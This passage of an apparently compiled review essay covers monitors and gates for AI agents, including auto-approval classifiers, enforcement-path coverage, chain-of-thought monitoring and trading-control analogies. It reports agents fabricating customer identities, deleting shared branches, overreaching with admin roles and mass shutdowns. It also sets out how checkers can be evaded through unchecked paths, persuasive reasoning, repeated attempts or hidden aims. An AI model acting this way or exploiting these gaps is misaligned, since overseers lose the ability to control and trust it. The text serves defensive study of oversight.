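| GPT-OSS-20B, airline | 22.7% | 0.0% | 23.3% | 0.0% |
| GPT-OSS-20B, retail | 21.2% | 0.0% | 21.5% | 0.6% |
| GLM-4-9B, airline | 28.7% | 0.7% | 25.3% | 4.7% |
| GLM-4-9B, retail | 4.9% | 2.6% | 5.5% | 2.9% |

The agents almost never completed a task safely even without the checker, so the checker didn't cause the low figures. If anything, it raised them slightly. It also at least doubled the amount of text the models had to process in nearly every setting, which is the "tax" in the title.

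The 94 percent figure applies only to GPT-OSS-20B on the retail tasks and is a share of proposed actions, not of conversations. The model usually broke the rules by making up a customer or order number, which it did in 93.7 percent of its retail conversations. In one of them, a customer was reluctant to share personal details, so the agent looked up a placeholder name and postcode, and the simulated shop accepted them. That agent had no checker, so it was not trying to get around a block.

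The checker seems to have missed many of these made-up numbers. In half of the retail conversations where this model had a checker, neither the checker nor the tools rejected anything, so the 94 percent can't include every made-up number.

After a rejection, the agents mostly repeated themselves or stalled. They were weak agents and broke the rules whether or not anyone was checking, so the study provides little evidence about agents that can plan around a check. Dantas and colleagues give the result their lowest rating for certainty and note that nobody has replicated it.

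Sah and colleagues suggest a gate that accepts a customer or order number only if an earlier tool result contained it. A simple monitor could enforce this fixed rule on the agent's trace. The gate would also catch a failure that the airline experiment could miss. That experiment measured success by the final database, so an agent that reached the right result with a made-up identity could have counted as a success. The two studies' success rates are therefore not comparable.

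### How much of an agent's activity a check covers

*guardscope* (Toyoda, Leung and U, 2026) examines the assumption that every action passes through the gate. It lists 15 paths by which an agent's decisions can take effect and identifies which ones a control could check from different positions.

A simple gateway is certain to check only one of the 15 paths. Controls inside the harness check five, and a control in the core of the operating system could check 13. Five of the paths bypass every control outside that core, so combining those controls would still leave the five unchecked. Most of the products that Toyoda and colleagues classified are in the positions that cover fewer paths.

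Controls in the operating system cover the most paths but have the least information about each action. They can record that a program opened a certain file, but not which tool call or task the action belonged to. In practice, they may also check fewer actions than their position in the system allows. The one such product that Toyoda and colleagues tested checked 7 of 15 sample actions.

The tests exercised only four of the 15 paths, and the rest of the coverage figures come from analysis. The count also weights every path equally, although an agent may do nearly all its work through one or two of them. A control on the busiest path could be enough to catch honest mistakes, but a planning agent could get around it through a single unchecked path.

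### Claude Code's auto mode

Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, used to ask its users to approve most commands. According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, users accepted 93 percent of these requests, and many had stopped paying close attention. Anthropic therefore built auto mode, in which a second language model decides whether to approve commands. Auto mode became the default for individual and team subscribers in August 2026.

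The checker is meant to prevent incidents like those in Anthropic's internal log. One agent misread an instruction and deleted branches (separate lines of work) from a shared code repository. Another tried to alter a live database. Anthropic attributes these incidents to overeagerness, meaning the agent was trying to help but went further than the user wanted.

The agent can read files without a check, and it can edit files within the project unchecked because users can review and undo those edits. The checker examines almost everything else, including system commands and web requests. It first makes a quick decision to allow or block the action, and it is instructed to block when in doubt. If it decides to block, it reviews the action at more length and makes a final decision.

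The checker receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. Anthropic removes the agent's reasoning and its messages to the user, because an agent could use them to talk the checker into a bad decision, for example by claiming that the user had already approved an action. Société Générale's staff were misled in a similar way when they accepted Kerviel's explanations. Anthropic also removes tool results, since these may contain planted instructions.

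Tests supported this choice. The checker caught fewer overeager actions when it also received the agent's messages and the tool results. It missed the fewest when it received only the tool calls, but then it blocked things that users had plainly asked for. Without the tool results, though, if the agent names a job that the user never mentioned, the checker can't determine whether the agent found the name or made it up. It could therefore miss the most common violation in Sah and colleagues' retail tasks.

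Anthropic published these error rates:

| Error | Quick answer alone | Full system |
|---|---|---|
| Blocked a harmless action (10,000 real actions) | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| Missed a real overeager action (52 cases) | 6.6% | 17% |
| Missed an artificial attempt to leak data (1,000 cases) | 1.8% | 5.7% |

The longer second check greatly reduces false alarms but lets through more of the dangerous actions. The 17 percent figure is based on only 52 cases, so the true rate could easily be anywhere from about 9 to 30 percent.

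In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the checker detected the danger but wrongly classified the action as one the user had agreed to. A user who asks an agent to "clean up" some proposed changes has not necessarily agreed to let it overwrite the shared history of the code. The command alone can't show what the user intended, just as orders alone can't show what the trader intended in a spoofing case.

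When the checker blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and an instruction to find a safer approach without working around the block. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, a person has to take over. A limit like this matters because an agent with more attempts is more likely to get one through. If each attempt had an independent 17 percent chance of passing, an agent that made three would succeed at least once 43 percent of the time. Similar attempts tend to fail together, which lowers that figure, but a planning agent could raise it by choosing the attempts most likely to pass.

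### Compared with human approval and a rival system

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) compares auto mode with the people it replaces. In an experiment with 1,053 paid testers, a clearly dangerous command replaced the text of one approval request partway through a coding session. Only 13.6 percent of the testers rejected it, while auto mode blocked 89 percent of the same commands. Testers rejected about 17 percent of dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5 percent after 50 or more requests.

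The testers had less to lose than real users because they were not working on their own projects, and Anthropic was evaluating its own product. But the gap is very large, and the decline over a session is consistent with how Citigroup's traders dismissed their pop-up warnings.

Anthropic also had Apollo Research attack the checker with artificial examples of dangerous behaviour. After Anthropic gave the checker more information, such as whether a code repository is public, the checker's miss rate on these attacks fell from 12 to 7 percent. Uploading code can be routine or a serious leak depending on where it goes, and a checker without that information cannot reliably distinguish the two.

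OpenAI built a similar system for its programming agent, Codex. Codex works inside a sandbox, a restricted part of the computer, and a second agent reviews its requests to act outside it. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) gives an illustration in which 9,280 of 10,000 actions stay inside the sandbox and the reviewer rejects 7 of the other 720. In tests on artificial cases, the reviewer caught 90.3 percent of overeager actions.

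OpenAI and Anthropic disagree about what a checker should receive. According to OpenAI's documentation, its checker receives the agent's visible messages and the relevant tool results, both of which Anthropic removes. Neither checker receives the agent's hidden reasoning.

OpenAI also puts fixed rules around the agent. *Running Codex safely* describes a network policy that allows expected destinations, blocks unwanted ones and requires approval for unfamiliar ones. This policy is close to the approved list that Arbital recommends.

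### The case for reading the chain of thought

Although these checkers are not shown the agent's reasoning, Trębacz and colleagues recommend monitoring its chain of thought as well as using their reviewer. They warn that the reviewer does not protect against a model that is strategically hiding its aims. Such a model could make a request that looks harmless, or do its harm inside the sandbox, where the reviewer doesn't look.

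Suppose an agent asked to tidy up old test results proposes to delete a folder. If the agent notes in its chain of thought that the folder contains evidence of a test it failed, a reader would have good reason to stop the deletion. The agent would propose the same command if it only wanted to save space.

There are several reasons not to rely on an agent's chain of thought. It may leave out what drove the decision, as it did for the models that seldom mentioned the hints they had used. Outsiders may also see less of it than the developer does. According to the AI Agent Index, a database of deployed agents, Codex shows users a summary, with more detail in a separate mode. And if a developer trains a model until a monitor stops flagging its reasoning, the model may learn to avoid certain words while keeping the same plan, just as a trading program can learn to avoid only the forms of spoofing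 that a detector catches.

The risk that an agent's reasoning will persuade its checker to allow an action that should be blocked is easier to deal with. A developer could have a separate monitor read the reasoning and let it add blocks but not remove them. Misleading reasoning could then, at most, stop that monitor from adding a block, and the check on actions would work as before. This would cause more false alarms, since either monitor could block a harmless action.

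Some evidence supports monitoring both an agent's reasoning and its actions. *CoT Red-Handed* found that scoring the two separately and then combining the scores worked better than monitoring either alone. Dantas and colleagues describe LlamaFirewall, a system that Meta uses, one part of which checks the chain of thought for signs that an agent has strayed from its goal. The whole system cut the success rate of prompt injection attacks on one benchmark by 90 percent, to 1.75 percent, but that figure doesn't isolate the reasoning check's contribution.

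An incriminating chain of thought is good evidence that something is wrong, but an innocent one is only weak evidence that an action is safe. An overseer can use the chain of thought to raise an alarm, but should not rely on it to approve a dangerous command.

### Rules for AI agents that trade

Existing trading rules apply to AI agents. The US market access rule covers the orders that brokers send to exchanges, so an agent's orders go through the same price, size and credit checks as anyone else's. In the EU, an agent that sets the price or quantity of an order is doing algorithmic trading. The firm using it must apply limits to the agent's orders, test the agent before use and have compliance staff with at least a general understanding of how it works. These rules cover outputs and the firm's procedures, and they don't depend on anyone reading the agent's reasoning.

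Official bodies are still working out what to add. FMSB (2026), a standards body for financial markets, wants clear accountability for the people who write, use and manage trading AI, consistent with the rules for manual trading. In February 2026 it also warned that new uses of AI could outpace specific guardrails, but said highly autonomous trading without human supervision was "not yet a reality in financial markets".

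Brokers have since begun connecting AI agents to their trading platforms, as Finance Magnates' *Getting to Know your (AI) Agent* reports. In June 2026 Sarah Breeden, a deputy governor of the Bank of England, said that such trading was too fast for a person to realistically review each action. The Bank is considering kill switches, among other measures. OECD's *Bank of England Warns of AI Trading Agents' Financial Risks* (2026) classes the matter as a hazard rather than an incident because no harm has occurred yet.

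A person who is too slow to approve each order will often be too slow to stop a bad series of them with a kill switch. The switch would have to trigger automatically, for example when losses or the number of orders reach a limit.

### Where the comparison with trading controls breaks down

Much of what brokers and exchanges have learned carries over to other AI agents. ESMA wants firms to check the parent order as well as the pieces, and Anthropic's checker treats a chain of commands as one action. The SEC does not let a broker's customers control their own limits, but programming agents give their users much more control. Anthropic reported in August 2026 that 25 percent of interactive Claude Code sessions started in a mode that skips permission checks. Another 2026 finding was that 5 percent of active command-line users had created a rule that allowed any system command. Some of these users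 may have had good reasons, such as working on an isolated machine.

Deciding what to count is the harder problem. A position limit works because every purchase adds to one total, and money gives traders a common scale for different products. Even swaps can be converted into an equivalent holding of shares. But there is no similar way to put a leaked password and a deleted database on a common scale.

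Counting still works for some agent actions. A gate can cap how much an agent spends, how many messages it sends or how many files it deletes, and the proof for the position limit applies to these caps almost unchanged. In one incident at Anthropic, an agent tried to shut down programs across about 2,000 units of a computing cluster and queued deletions that would have destroyed training work on hundreds of processors. Auto mode stopped it, but a cap of 50 shutdowns an hour would also have prevented most of the damage, without any judgment about what the agent was doing.

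In another of Anthropic's cases, a user asked for read-only access to billing information, and the agent was about to grant a role with full administrative control. Auto mode caught the mistake by comparing that role with the access the user had requested. A cap would not have caught it, because it was a single action on a single account. A designer could instead score each action's potential harm, say 1 for deleting a temporary file and 1,000 for granting full control, and limit the total. But someone would have to score every action in advance, and the right score depends on the circumstances, since some users do ask for full control.
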